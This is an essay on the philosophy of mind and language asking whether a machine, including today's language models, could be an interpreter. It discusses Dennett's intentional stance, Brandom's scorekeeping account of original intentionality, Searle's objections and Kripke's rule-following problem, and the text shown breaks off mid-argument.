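# Can a machine be an interpreter? Non-derived intentionality and the attribution of meaning in artificial systems

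## The question of who can be an interpreter

In the philosophy of mind and language, an interpreter is a system that attributes beliefs, commitments or meanings to others. People do this all the time, as when a driver slows down because she thinks the cyclist ahead has not noticed an opening car door. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs depends on interpretation, so that a thing believes something if interpreters can properly treat it as believing it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) is among the most detailed theories of meaning as a social practice, pointed out that a view of this kind leaves the interpreter unexplained. This gap is hard to ignore when the view is applied to machines. On some versions of it even a chess computer has beliefs, but it is much less clear whether a machine could attribute beliefs to others.

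### Derived and non-derived content

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or having content. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk and the fridge, and the sentence "There is milk in the fridge" has the same content. A puddle is not about anything. The term has little to do with doing something on purpose. It entered modern philosophy through the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who took intentionality to be the defining feature of the mental.

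Intentional states differ from ordinary relations between things in two ways. First, their objects need not exist. Explorers searched for El Dorado although there was no such city, but nobody can kick a ball that does not exist. Second, it matters how the believer thinks of the object. A customer may believe that the man at the counter is rude without believing that the owner of the shop is rude, even if the man at the counter is the owner. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used this second difference as a working test: an idiom is intentional if replacing one name with another name for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one.

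Some things, such as marks on paper, have derived intentionality, which means they have content only because someone else takes them to mean something. Brandom's example is the signal in Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, "One if by land, and two if by sea". Two lanterns in the church tower meant that the British were coming by water. If Revere and his friends had agreed on the reverse code, the same two lanterns would have meant that the British were coming by land.

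Non-derived intentionality, which Brandom calls original intentionality, is content that does not come from outside interpreters. The watcher on the far bank is the obvious candidate for having it in the story. He sees two lights and comes to believe that the troops are crossing the water, and it seems that nobody else had to give his belief that content. Philosophers disagree about whether this is so and, if it is, what explains it. John Searle, for instance, held that the content of minds is intrinsic to them, while Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality.

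### Dennett's intentional stance

Brandom approaches the problem through Dennett's account of belief. Dennett first explains what it is to treat something as having beliefs, then explains when such treatment is proper, and finally claims that being an intentional system is nothing more than being properly treated as one.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described treating something as a rational agent as one of several strategies for predicting its behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance requires less knowledge. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it will work as designed, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium still requires physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats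 the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

To fill in the details, the predictor credits the system with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie from a trusted friend, and most of the beliefs in that explanation will themselves be true. The predictor also starts by assuming that the system is ideally rational, and revises this downwards as mistakes come to light. In his earlier paper, Dennett applied the method to a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese without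 having studied mice in mazes.

The same paper's main example is a machine. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to predict by following the code, so an opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational given the position and the goals of the game. The stance rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to the few that a rational player might choose.

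If the intentional stance applied to everything, it could not distinguish things that have beliefs from things that don't. Dennett raised this difficulty against himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the prediction that it will stay put would come true every time. The lectern doesn't qualify as a believer because treating it this way adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew what it would do and tailored the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives predictions that no other practicable method can supply.

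For Dennett, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Belief might still seem to depend on the observer's ignorance, since a clever engineer doesn't need the stance to predict a thermostat, and a sufficiently clever Martian physicist might not need it to predict human beings. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anybody looks for it. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They still would not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

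Dennett later argued that being a true believer consists in being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and that to believe some particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Ten years earlier, he had said only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer explains and predicts its moves, and had set aside whether it really has them. He defended the stronger claim by starting with a thermostat and adding to it. A bare thermostat's states could be described as beliefs about a room, but the description is loose, because the same device wired to a tank would regulate water. If an engineer adds an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel, the device suits fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states become more specifically about heat and that room. Human beings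 are very much further along this series, but Dennett saw no point in it at which real representation begins.

### The attributor that the stance presupposes

Dennett's 1971 definition counts something as an intentional system only relative to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behavior. Brandom's question in *Making It Explicit* (pp. 55–60) is about this interpreter. An interpreter who treats the mouse as believing that there is a cat on the left takes something to be the case about the mouse. The attribution has content, it can be mistaken, and the interpreter draws conclusions from it. So only an intentional system can attribute beliefs. Explaining intentionality by appeal to the intentional stance therefore presupposes an intentional system, and doesn't yet explain what makes that system intentional.

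Dennett was aware of the dependence. Without systems that talk, he wrote in a passage that Brandom quotes, "there would be no ascribing beliefs, no theorizing, no assuming rationality, no predicting". He returned to the matter in his story of the Martians, where one of them enters a prediction contest with a human being. A Martian who makes a wager with an opponent is already treating the opponent as a believer. Dennett concluded that Martians might conceivably fail to recognise human beings as intentional systems but could not lack the concept, because anything that observes, theorises, predicts and communicates must view itself as one. This is a substantial condition on interpreters, but Dennett mentions it only as an aside and does not say what viewing oneself in this way consists in.

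Brandom distinguishes simple intentional systems, whose behaviour others can properly make sense of by attributing beliefs and desires to them, from interpreting intentional systems, which can also do the attributing. The frog that catches flies and the robot that runs a maze are simple systems, and on Brandom's account whatever content their states have comes from the interpreters who make sense of them. *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* draws a related line between sapience, which concerns understanding, and the mere reliable responsiveness that animals share with thermostats and land mines. Brandom treats sentience, the capacity to be awake and aware, separately, and regards it as exclusively biological so far as anyone yet knows. Dennett's series from the thermostat to the human being has no such break between simple systems and interpreters.

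A defender of Dennett could reply that interpreting is just another capacity we can attribute from the intentional stance. Dennett's own chess example suggests this, since he allowed that a good prediction of the computer's move might depend on whether the computer has information about its opponent's inability to see four moves ahead. If crediting the machine with beliefs about its opponent's limits improves the prediction, then by Dennett's standard it has those beliefs and is already something of an interpreter. But then whether something is an interpreter depends on what another interpreter can properly attribute to it.

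The lanterns have their content because the watcher takes them in a certain way, and his taking them that way also has content. If that content is derived too, someone else must take the watcher to be taking the lanterns as a signal, and the same question arises about this third party. If all content were derived, this regress would never end, and no interpreter would have any content to give. Brandom concludes that an account of attributed content is incomplete until it explains how some content can be original.

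The argument is strongest for the lanterns, whose meaning changes as soon as the people involved agree on a different code. It is harder to apply to the frog, because redescribing a frog does not change what it does about flies, and the pattern that Dennett points to would exist without observers. He can therefore say that a believer needs no actual interpreter. It is enough that the stance would work if someone adopted it, so no chain of actual attributions begins. I think this reply partly escapes the argument.

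The clause "if someone adopted it" still refers to an interpreter, and which patterns count as visible from the stance depends on what that interpreter can see.

Dennett stopped the regress another way. He wrote in 1971 that a theorist who calls a brain event a signal takes out a loan of intelligence, because a signal is useless without something that can read it. The theorist repays the loan by replacing the reader with mechanisms that need no understanding of their own, and Dennett cited artificial intelligence research as an example of how to do this. Dennett's regress therefore ends in machinery, while Brandom's ends in a practice in which the members of a community interpret one another and no outsider has to supply the content. A machine's prospects as an interpreter look quite different depending on which account is right.

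The phrase "prospective interpreter", a convenient name for the missing term, comes from the British philosopher David Roden's 2017 chapter *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. Brandom does not use it in his discussion on pages 55 to 62. Glossing page 59 of Brandom's book, Roden argues that anyone who does not understand what counts as a prospective interpreter has not understood what it is to attribute intentionality. The adjective shifts the emphasis somewhat, from Brandom's question of what interpreters do to the candidates for that role, including artificial ones that nobody has built yet.

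It is also unclear which concepts a candidate would need. Donald Davidson, who also tied thought to interpretation, held that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. Laurier (2001), in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, reads Brandom as keeping the requirement of mutual interpretation while dropping the demand that every thinker have the concept of a concept. If Laurier is right, a candidate could treat others as bound by what they say before it had any theory of what they are doing, which would be a lower bar for machines and children alike.

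### Language models and what there is to ask about them

The machines now in question are mostly language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections. Given a passage, a language model computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. A program selects one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further on people's ratings of its answers, or on whether it completed a task such as writing code that passes a test. The resulting systems hold conversations, answer questions and write software. Developers also connect models to other programs to build what they call agents, though these may not be agents in the philosopher's sense. When the model produces a command in the right format, such as one to search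 the web or edit a file, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back as text. This cycle can repeat many times without a person stepping in, and several agents can send messages to one another.

Dennett's stance applies easily to these systems. A programmer who expects an agent to open a certain file because it "wants" the test to pass is already taking that stance. Unlike the chess computer of 1971, a language model can also produce sentences that attribute beliefs to others. Asked why a colleague missed a meeting, it may reply that she probably thought it was on Thursday, as a person would when attributing a false belief. But the reply doesn't establish that the model is attributing anything, because a signal can convey information without doing so, as two lanterns did when they signaled that the British were coming by sea.

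One question is whether an artificial system could be an interpreter, meaning that it attributes beliefs or commitments to others and does not merely produce sentences that its readers take as attributions. A second question, easily confused with the first, is whether the system's outputs or internal states could have non-derived content. For Brandom the two questions have the same answer, since he holds that original content belongs to those who interpret one another. A philosopher who grounds content in something other than interpretation could answer yes to one and no to the other.

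The remaining questions are whether a system can be an agent, acting for reasons of its own, and whether it needs a language or a place in a community to do so. Dennett thought people could treat a chess computer as an intentional system whatever its position "in the community of moral agents". Roden suspects there could be agents that are not social and do not use language, and he asks what entitles anyone to rule them out in advance. If he is right, a machine might fail every test for being an interpreter and still be an agent.

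## Brandom's account of the interpreter as a scorekeeper

If content originates among people who interpret one another, we should be able to describe what those people do without assuming that their thoughts already have content. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes them as keeping score. Each speaker tracks what the others have committed themselves to by speaking and acting, and which of these commitments they are entitled to. Brandom adapted the comparison from the philosopher David Lewis, who had likened conversation to baseball. In baseball, the count of balls and strikes determines how the next pitch can affect the batter, and each pitch changes the count. Similarly, according to Brandom's *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge.

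Brandom uses normative words such as "correct", "committed" and "entitled" to describe this game. He avoids relying on "means" and "refers to", because he wants to explain meaning and reference.

### Content as a role in reasoning

Commitments are to claims with content, so Brandom needs to explain what gives a claim its content. His account is inferentialism, the view that a claim has its content because of what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege, who noticed that "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same consequences as "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". He counted the two sentences as having the same conceptual content, even if they differ slightly in sense. Brandom discusses this passage in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* because in it Frege identifies content with whatever affects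 the possible inferences.

Brandom explains the content of sentences before that of words, since only a sentence can serve as a premise or a conclusion. He finds the same priority in Wittgenstein's remark that a speaker makes a move in a language game only by uttering a sentence. Words get their content from what they contribute to sentences. Roughly, two words have the same role if swapping one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one.

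Most of the inferences that matter here are what Brandom, following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, calls material inferences, which the rules of formal logic do not license. Sellars, from whom Brandom took much of this account, gave the examples of inferring from "A is to the east of B" that B is to the west of A, and from "Lightning is seen now" that thunder will be heard soon. Somebody who agreed that Prague is east of Paris but denied that Paris is west of Prague would not have understood "east".

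A word's links to other words are not always enough to give it its meaning. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, calls the view that they are enough hyperinferentialism. He accepts it for logical words such as "and", whose whole use consists in rules for introducing them into an argument and drawing conclusions from them, but rejects it for "red". A person might know that scarlet things are red, that red things are coloured and that nothing red is green, and still be unable to pick out a red thing by looking. Using "red" correctly includes applying it to visible red things, and that application is not inferred from anything.

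Sellars called steps from perception into speech "language-entry moves" and steps from speech into action "language-exit moves". Brandom builds both into his theory. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever is associated with death. Its members see a white thing, apply their word for white, and keep away. Seeing and keeping away are not sentences, but anyone who uses the word endorses the step from one to the other. Brandom counts this step as inferential in a broad sense, and adds that their word would mean something a little different from our "white".

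A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees red can make only the entry move. It can be as reliable as a human observer, but on Brandom's account it does not grasp what it has committed itself to, for example, that the thing is coloured and is not green.

### What an assertion does

For Brandom, undertaking a commitment means doing something that entitles other people to treat you as committed. He illustrates this with the eighteenth-century practice of taking the king's or queen's shilling. A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, whatever he thought he was doing. Others could then properly demand that he serve, and he might face a court martial if he failed to turn up.

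On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts that the bridge is closed takes responsibility for the claim and has to defend it against any suitable challenge. Her listeners may then repeat the claim and, if asked how they know, refer the questioner to her. People normally treat a speaker as entitled to her claim until there is reason to doubt it, so conversations don't become endless demands for proof. Once challenged, she can support the claim with another, defer to someone else, or withdraw it.

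Brandom calls being committed or entitled a normative status, and calls taking someone to be committed or entitled a normative attitude. People can be mistaken about a status. For example, a recruit may wrongly deny that he has enlisted, or a sergeant may insist that a man has enlisted when he hasn't.

Three relations between claims tell a scorekeeper how to revise the score. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets them out compactly, and they are easy to apply to a claim about a bear:

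- An inference is commitment-preserving if anyone committed to the premises counts as committed to the conclusion. Someone who is committed to "That is a bear" is committed to "That is an animal".
- An inference is entitlement-preserving if entitlement to the premises counts, unless something defeats it, as entitlement to the conclusion. Someone entitled to "These are fresh bear tracks" is usually entitled to "There is a bear nearby", but loses that entitlement on learning that a practical joker made the tracks.
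- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Nobody can be entitled to both "That is a bear" and "That is a dog" about the same animal.

Brandom regards commitment-preserving inference as a generalisation of deductive reasoning, and entitlement-preserving inference as a generalisation of inductive reasoning. Incompatibility yields a further kind of entailment. If everything that is incompatible with "That is an animal" is also incompatible with "That is a bear", then being a bear entails being an animal, and this would hold even if circumstances were very different.

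Brandom presents these as rules about inferring, but MacFarlane argues that they are rules for keeping score. If a claim you accept implies something absurd, it may be sensible to give up the claim, though until you do, others can still hold you to the absurd conclusion. MacFarlane also points out that the score doesn't record why anyone said anything. Suppose someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, and Tom replies that it is a red Winesap. A scorekeeper who thinks that red Winesaps are ripe will restore Tom's entitlement to the claim, even if Tom saw no connection between the two remarks. The objection counts somewhat against the slogan that inferring is the key to meaning, but less against Brandom's account of the interpreter, because keeping score is the interpreter's task.

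### One remark and two sets of books

Suppose that Anna and Ben are walking home at dusk and see a large dark animal beside a farm fence. Anna says, "That is a bear." Ben recognises Bruno, the farmer's Newfoundland dog, whom Anna has never met. Before he replies, his score might look like this:

| Claim | Does Anna acknowledge it? | Does Ben count Anna as committed to it? | Does Ben accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
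| That is a bear. | Yes, she said so. | Yes. | No. |
| That is an animal. | She has not said so. | Yes, because bears are animals. | Yes. |
| That is not a dog. | She has not said so. | Yes, because no bear is a dog. | No. |
| That is Bruno. | No. | No. | Yes. |
| Bruno is a bear. | No, she has never heard of Bruno. | Yes, since the animal is in fact Bruno. | No. |

Ben can count Anna as committed to "That is an animal" without supposing that she thought of the sentence, because her claim commits her to it either way. Similarly, someone who says that a coin is copper is committed to its melting at copper's melting point, even if she doesn't know what that is.

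The last row is more surprising. Ben reaches "Bruno is a bear" by combining Anna's claim with his own belief that the animal is Bruno. Anna would not put it that way, and it would be misleading to tell the farmer that she had. For Brandom, though, what she has committed herself to depends on the facts as well as on her beliefs. Ben has to work out her commitment from his own view of the facts, and Anna might work it out differently.

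Ben records Anna's entitlement to her claim separately from her commitment to it. He may think she is wrong but still entitled to the claim, perhaps because she is good at spotting wildlife and the animal does look like a bear. However, he can't say that she knows it is a bear, because he doesn't accept that claim himself. On Brandom's account, crediting someone with knowledge requires attributing a commitment to her, attributing entitlement to that commitment, and accepting the same claim oneself.

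The animal barks, and Anna says, "What a nice dog!" Unless she takes back her earlier claim, "That is a bear", Ben now counts her as committed to two incompatible claims and should not treat her as entitled to either. Once she withdraws the earlier claim, he removes it from her score, along with "That is not a dog", which she was committed to only because of it. He keeps "That is an animal", because dogs are animals too. The earlier claim no longer blocks her entitlement to "That is a dog".

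MacFarlane finds an awkward consequence in Brandom's treatment of entitlement. Brandom holds that every commitment-preserving inference also preserves entitlement. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so a scorekeeper who knows this should count anyone entitled to "Phosphorus is bright" as entitled to "Hesperus is bright", even someone who believes they are different bodies. Similarly, if Anna is entitled to say that the animal is by the fence, Ben would have to count her as entitled to say that Bruno is by the fence, which is strange because she has never heard of Bruno. Brandom could avoid this result by restricting which of the scorekeeper's own beliefs bear on another person's entitlements, which would leave the rest of the table unchanged.

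### What a belief is about

When Ben meets the farmer, he can report Anna's belief in two ways. He might say, "Anna believed that the animal by your fence was a bear." Philosophers call this a de dicto ascription, since it states her belief in terms she would accept. Or he might say, "Anna believed of your dog that it was a bear." This is a de re ascription, which uses Ben's terms to pick out what her belief is about.

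In the de re version, Ben attributes "it was a bear" to Anna and vouches for "your dog" himself. If the farmer answers that his dog has been locked in the kitchen all evening, Ben, not Anna, has something to explain. According to Brandom, "of" and "about", used this way, make explicit the difference between undertaking a commitment and attributing it to someone else.

The distinction also explains the test Dennett used for intentional idioms. Ben can replace "your dog" with "Bruno" in the de re report and it will remain true, because that phrase expresses his own commitments. If he makes the same change inside the "that" clause, he reports Anna as believing that Bruno was a bear, which attributes to her a belief in terms she could not have used.

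De re ascription matters to Brandom beyond grammar because he uses it to explain how claims are about things. An inferentialist starts from the relations between claims, so critics may wonder how the theory can connect claims to the bears and dogs they are about. Brandom grants that there is no inference without reference. He aims to show that people who keep two sets of books in the right way already treat one another's claims as being about things. He could then describe what they are doing without assuming the notion of "about" from the start.

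Keeping two sets of books also helps with an old difficulty for inferentialism, which is that what follows from a claim depends on what else one believes. If Anna and Ben have different beliefs about bears, the sentence "That is a bear" will have different consequences for each of them, and perhaps a different content. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed Brandom to say which inferences fix a word's meaning. Sellars's answer was to count only inferences that would still hold in other circumstances. If this nickel were copper, it would melt at copper's melting point, but putting it in my pocket with copper coins would not make it copper. Brandom thinks this approach is workable, but he follows the American philosopher W. V. Quine in refusing to separate the inferences that give a word its meaning from those that merely reflect facts about the world.

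That leaves Brandom with a problem about communication. The physicist Ernest Rutherford believed that electrons orbit the nucleus, and his theory differed so much from ours that he may have meant something different by "electron". If he did, it is hard to see how anyone today could disagree with him. Brandom answers that to understand a remark is to be able to work out what follows from it for the speaker and what follows from it for oneself, and to move between the two. The speaker and the listener need not attach the same meaning to it. Ben uses Anna's beliefs to predict that she will back away from the fence, and his own to conclude that the farmer has left the gate open again. He learns something from her remark even though he thinks it is false.

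This seems right as an account of much ordinary conversation. But two speakers still need enough overlap to get started, and Fodor argued that they could have none, since the words they used to state their shared inferences would also differ in meaning. Brandom replies that the overlap can be described without mentioning meanings. Rutherford, like us, would have said "electron" on seeing lightning, and he would have avoided touching bare metal that he described as carrying a heavy flow of electrons. Such similarities come in degrees, so on this view understanding does too.

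### How the idea of error arises

In his books, Ben separates what Anna takes to be true from what is true. At first, this is only a difference between her opinion and his, but Anna keeps books too. In hers, she records Ben's belief that the animal is a dog as something he accepts and she doesn't. If a third walker sees that it is a black calf, she will mark both of them wrong. Ben can therefore understand that other people assess his beliefs as he assesses Anna's, and that he might be the one who is mistaken.

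In Brandom's account, no scorekeeper's record is the official one. Every scorekeeper distinguishes between what is so and what somebody merely takes to be so, though they disagree about which claims belong in which category. Brandom aims to derive only this shared distinction from the structure of scorekeeping. The structure does not settle particular questions, such as whether a given animal is a dog.

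On Brandom's account, the claim that the animal is a dog differs from the claim that some scorekeeper accepts that it is, because the two have different consequences. If the animal is a dog, it will probably bark, whereas if Ben thinks it is a dog, he will expect it to bark. The animal could also have been there when nobody was around to think anything about it. Brandom can therefore reply to the objection that three people may all be wrong and that he has described only a collection of opinions. He explains how people come to treat their claims as answerable to the animal, but whether it is a dog depends on the animal. It is harder to settle whether such practices really make claims answerable to things or only make people behave as though their claims were answerable.

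### Why undertaking and attributing come together

On Brandom's account, undertaking a commitment depends on others who can attribute it, just as accepting a coin counts as enlisting only if there are people who treat it that way. A system that produced sentences but never kept score would be like the lanterns or the frog. Others could hold it to what it said, but its commitments would exist only in their scorekeeping.

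It is less obvious that anyone who attributes commitments must also undertake them. Even a clerk who only recorded other people's claims would have to decide what follows from each one, and would rely on a view of what follows from what. To work out what Anna is committed to given that the animal is Bruno, the clerk must accept that the animal is Bruno. Nor can the clerk treat a claim as true without accepting it. A clerk who accepted no claims would have nothing to compare other people's claims with, and so no use for the idea that any of them was wrong.

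Brandom describes the basic social relation as one between "I" and "thou". He contrasts it with theories that explain correctness by comparing an individual with the whole group, such as the view that a word is used correctly if the community would approve of that use. He complains that such theories treat the community as a person who makes judgements. Approval comes from particular people, who often disagree. Worse, if the group's verdict settled what was correct, the group could never be wrong. In the case of Anna and Ben, each assesses the other, and neither's assessment settles what is correct.

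This is how Brandom arrives at the claim, on page 61 of *Making It Explicit*, that "only communities, not individuals" can have original intentionality. Anna's commitments have content partly because Ben and others treat them as having it, and theirs have content partly because people like Anna do the same for them. The content of each person's commitments therefore depends on someone else, but the content of the group's commitments as a whole depends on nobody outside the group, so it is original. The community need not be large, since the relation between "I" and "thou" does not seem to require more than two members.

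Brandom's social account of scorekeeping can accommodate a castaway who talks to herself, because she learned from others how to keep score and can apply it to yesterday's diary. Someone who had always been alone is a harder case. She could correct an earlier entry, but both entries would be hers, and it is unclear what would make the second one better and not just later. Those who think a solitary thinker is possible will reply that the world would make it better. If the berries she had labelled safe made her ill, she had a reason to change the label. Brandom can accept that her behaviour improved, but he would deny that this is enough to make her labels claims.

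### Searle's regress and Brandom's reply

Appealing to a community may seem only to spread the original problem among more people. Two towers with lanterns in them do not come to mean anything by facing each other. Searle in effect objects that people can give content to marks and sounds only because they already have contentful mental states. If those states got their content from how other people take them, the regress of interpreters would start again, so Searle holds that the content of minds is intrinsic.

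Brandom replies that taking something in a certain way can be something people do, and need not consist in having a belief about it. He draws on Wittgenstein's argument about rules. If a person needed a second rule to tell her how to apply the first, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on, and would never apply any of them. At some point she must be able to act correctly without consulting a rule. In the same way, people must be able to treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect before they have any sentences for saying so.

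Brandom imagines a community without language in which only people who show a leaf from a certain tree may enter a particular hut. The others beat anyone who goes in without one. They thereby treat entering without a leaf as incorrect, and they can do so without believing that leaves are required. The punishment might also change what someone is allowed to do. Those who enter without a leaf may be barred from the weekly festival, so breaking one norm affects their standing under another. Sanctions in language are largely of this kind. When a boy has cried wolf too often, people stop treating his cries as a reason to run for help.

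The leaf does not yet have meaning in the way a sentence does, because the practice around it has norms but no reasons. For sentences, people must treat one performance as committing a speaker to others, supporting others or ruling others out, and must keep score accordingly. Brandom claims that people can do all this in practice before they acquire words such as "if" and "not", which let them say what they have been doing. "If that is a bear, it is an animal" makes explicit an inference that speakers already treated as good.

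This partly answers Searle, because it shows that he cannot simply assume that treating something as meaningful always depends on an earlier belief. It doesn't by itself show that practice is enough to produce content, and two difficulties remain. One is that any finite run of beatings fits many different norms, so the pattern in whom people beat cannot determine which norm is in force. Brandom agrees, and so does not reduce norms to patterns of behaviour. People can beat someone wrongly, and whether they have done so is another normative matter. He accepts that norms depend on further norms "all the way down". A philosopher who hoped to start from plain facts about behaviour will feel that Brandom has explained the mind by appealing to norms that he leaves unexplained.

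The other difficulty is explaining what it is to be committed to a claim. Commitment and entitlement are supposed to resemble obligation and permission, but while we understand what it is to be obliged to pay taxes, it is much less clear what it would be to be obliged to the claim that frogs are amphibians. MacFarlane considers whether the commitment is an obligation to assert the claim and everything that follows from it, and rejects this because infinitely many things follow. Defining it instead as an obligation to defend one's entitlement to the commitment when challenged is circular, since we would already need to know which commitment was in question. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison with obligation and permission cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all.

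MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers with notebooks. Each has a page for every other player, with a red column and a yellow column, and consults a rule book to decide which sentences to write in which column. A player can be sanctioned for having a sentence in the red column that isn't in the yellow one. MacFarlane says these people are playing Brandom's game, although nobody has mentioned commitment or entitlement. Having a sentence in the red column is like having a strike in baseball. A strike is not itself an obligation, but three of them affect what a player must do.

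Brandom describes commitments and entitlements as things to keep score with. He explains the status of being committed through the attitude of attributing a commitment, which is, to begin with, a willingness to sanction the person in certain circumstances. MacFarlane replies that those are exactly the circumstances in which the person lacks entitlement to the commitment, and that Brandom has not yet explained what it is to attribute that entitlement. Unless he can do so, his theory describes how the parts of the scorekeeping game depend on one another without explaining them in terms of anything simpler.

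That would be a serious failure if Brandom needed a reduction to answer Searle. But it may be enough for him that the players can do these things in practice before they have explicit beliefs about them, whatever vocabulary the theorist has to use. The notebooks do make it clearer that much of scorekeeping is bookkeeping, and that the columns are more than a record because the players treat the entries as reasons to hold one another to account.

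### What a candidate would have to do

The following qualifications for interpreters are reconstructed from Brandom's account of scorekeeping. He gives no such list himself, and a defender of his view might divide them differently.

1. It makes claims that others can hold it to, and when they challenge a claim it defends it, defers to someone else or withdraws it.
2. It keeps track of what others are committed and entitled to, and updates this as they speak and act.
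3. It treats some material inferences as good and others as bad, and does not allow anyone entitlement to incompatible claims.
4. It can apply words such as "bear" in response to what is around it, and what it accepts makes a difference to what it does. (Purely logical talk would not require this.)
5. It keeps what it accepts apart from what it attributes to others, and can work out the consequences of a remark from either point of view.
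6. It treats others differently when they claim what they are not entitled to, and its own standing can suffer in the same way.
7. It belongs to a community in which others keep score on it as it does on them.

A candidate cannot meet the last condition alone, however capable it is, because meeting it also depends on what others do. The first six conditions describe abilities and ways of treating others, and Brandom's separate argument about artificial intelligence concerns whether anyone could program such abilities out of simpler ones. None of the conditions mentions sentience or a biological material.

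## The objection that the account never says what could be an interpreter

A turnstile lets people with tickets through and stops everyone else, but nobody thinks it credits anyone with a right to enter. A human ticket-taker does much the same thing, but does credit people with that right. Brandom's conditions on interpreters depend on this difference, because an interpreter must treat others as committed and entitled, not merely react to them. His critics argue that he can't explain the difference without already assuming that there are interpreters. Roden calls this the norm-grounding problem, the problem of explaining what makes a stretch of behaviour the observance of one norm rather than another that it fits equally well.

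### Rules, regularities and quus

Brandom raises the problem at the beginning of *Making It Explicit*, where he rejects two simpler accounts of norms. He calls the first regulism. It is the view that following a norm means following an explicit rule, and it leads to Wittgenstein's regress of rules for applying rules. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, gives the example of a speaker whose rule is to apply "green" to green things. She might take the rule to cover green things she examines before tomorrow and blue things after that. (Nelson Goodman's word for this kind of concept is "grue".) If she wrote a second rule to exclude this reading, she could misread that rule too.

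The other account, regularism, equates following a norm with behaving regularly. It avoids the regress, because people can behave regularly without consulting anything. But any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns that continue differently, and nothing in the behaviour determines which one later behaviour has to match. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection.

The best-known example comes from another American philosopher, Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In it, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All her answers agree with addition, but they also agree with a function Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If she is then asked for 68 + 57, the answer is 125 if she has been adding all along and 5 if she has been following quus, and her past answers are consistent with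 either.

Asking her more questions doesn't settle the matter. Roden defines a similar function, "wuss", which differs from addition only when one of the numbers is 58 or more.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus | Wuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 | 58 |
| 58 and 1 | 59 | 5 | 5 |

If she answers 58 to the second question, she has not been following quus, unless she has made a mistake. If she answers 59 to the third, she has not been following wuss either. But another function departs from addition at 59, another at 60, and so on without end. To say that she is following the simplest of these rules, somebody has to judge which one is simplest, and a person who had grown up with quus might find addition stranger than quus.

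Perhaps her rule depends on how she would answer if asked, not only on how she has answered so far. Brandom follows Kripke in rejecting this proposal too, because it leaves no room for error. Suppose she is so tired that she would forget to carry a digit and answer 115 to 68 + 57. If whatever she is disposed to say is correct, then 115 is correct by her rule, and she can never get a sum wrong. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly. Roden mentions a proposal by the philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil, on which two people might give identical answers although one is disposed to add and the other is disposed to follow quus but something blocks that disposition. If this works, some errors are cases of a blocked disposition.

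Kripke raised the same difficulty for calculating machines. If a pocket calculator overheats and displays 115, we call this a malfunction because its designers meant it to add. Without the designers, we could equally say it had correctly computed some other function. The calculator's standard of correctness is therefore derived, like the meaning of Revere's lanterns. A machine that was an interpreter in its own right would need a standard that didn't come from its makers in this way.

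### The ticket-taker's door

Brandom instead explains normative statuses by the attitudes people take to one another. He accepts that creatures that couldn't yet speak must have been capable of these attitudes, since linguistic animals descended from nonlinguistic ones and "did not arise by magic". He therefore says that the abilities involved are built from reliable dispositions to respond differently to different stimuli. In one of his examples, a ticket-taker gives tickets their authority by treating them as authorising people to go through the door, much as the recruiting officer and his colleagues make taking a coin count as enlisting.

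Roden uses the same example to show that the gerrymandering objection applies here too. Suppose that one evening, at a gathering of people without language, the ticket-taker opens the door to forty people with tickets and keeps it shut for three people without them. All forty happen to have been born within five miles of the hall. These events fit the obvious rule, that a ticket entitles its holder to enter, but they also fit a rule that admits only ticket-holders born nearby. They fit a rule that admits everybody if the ticket-taker was wrong to refuse the three, and a rule that admits nobody if opening the door was a mistake every time.

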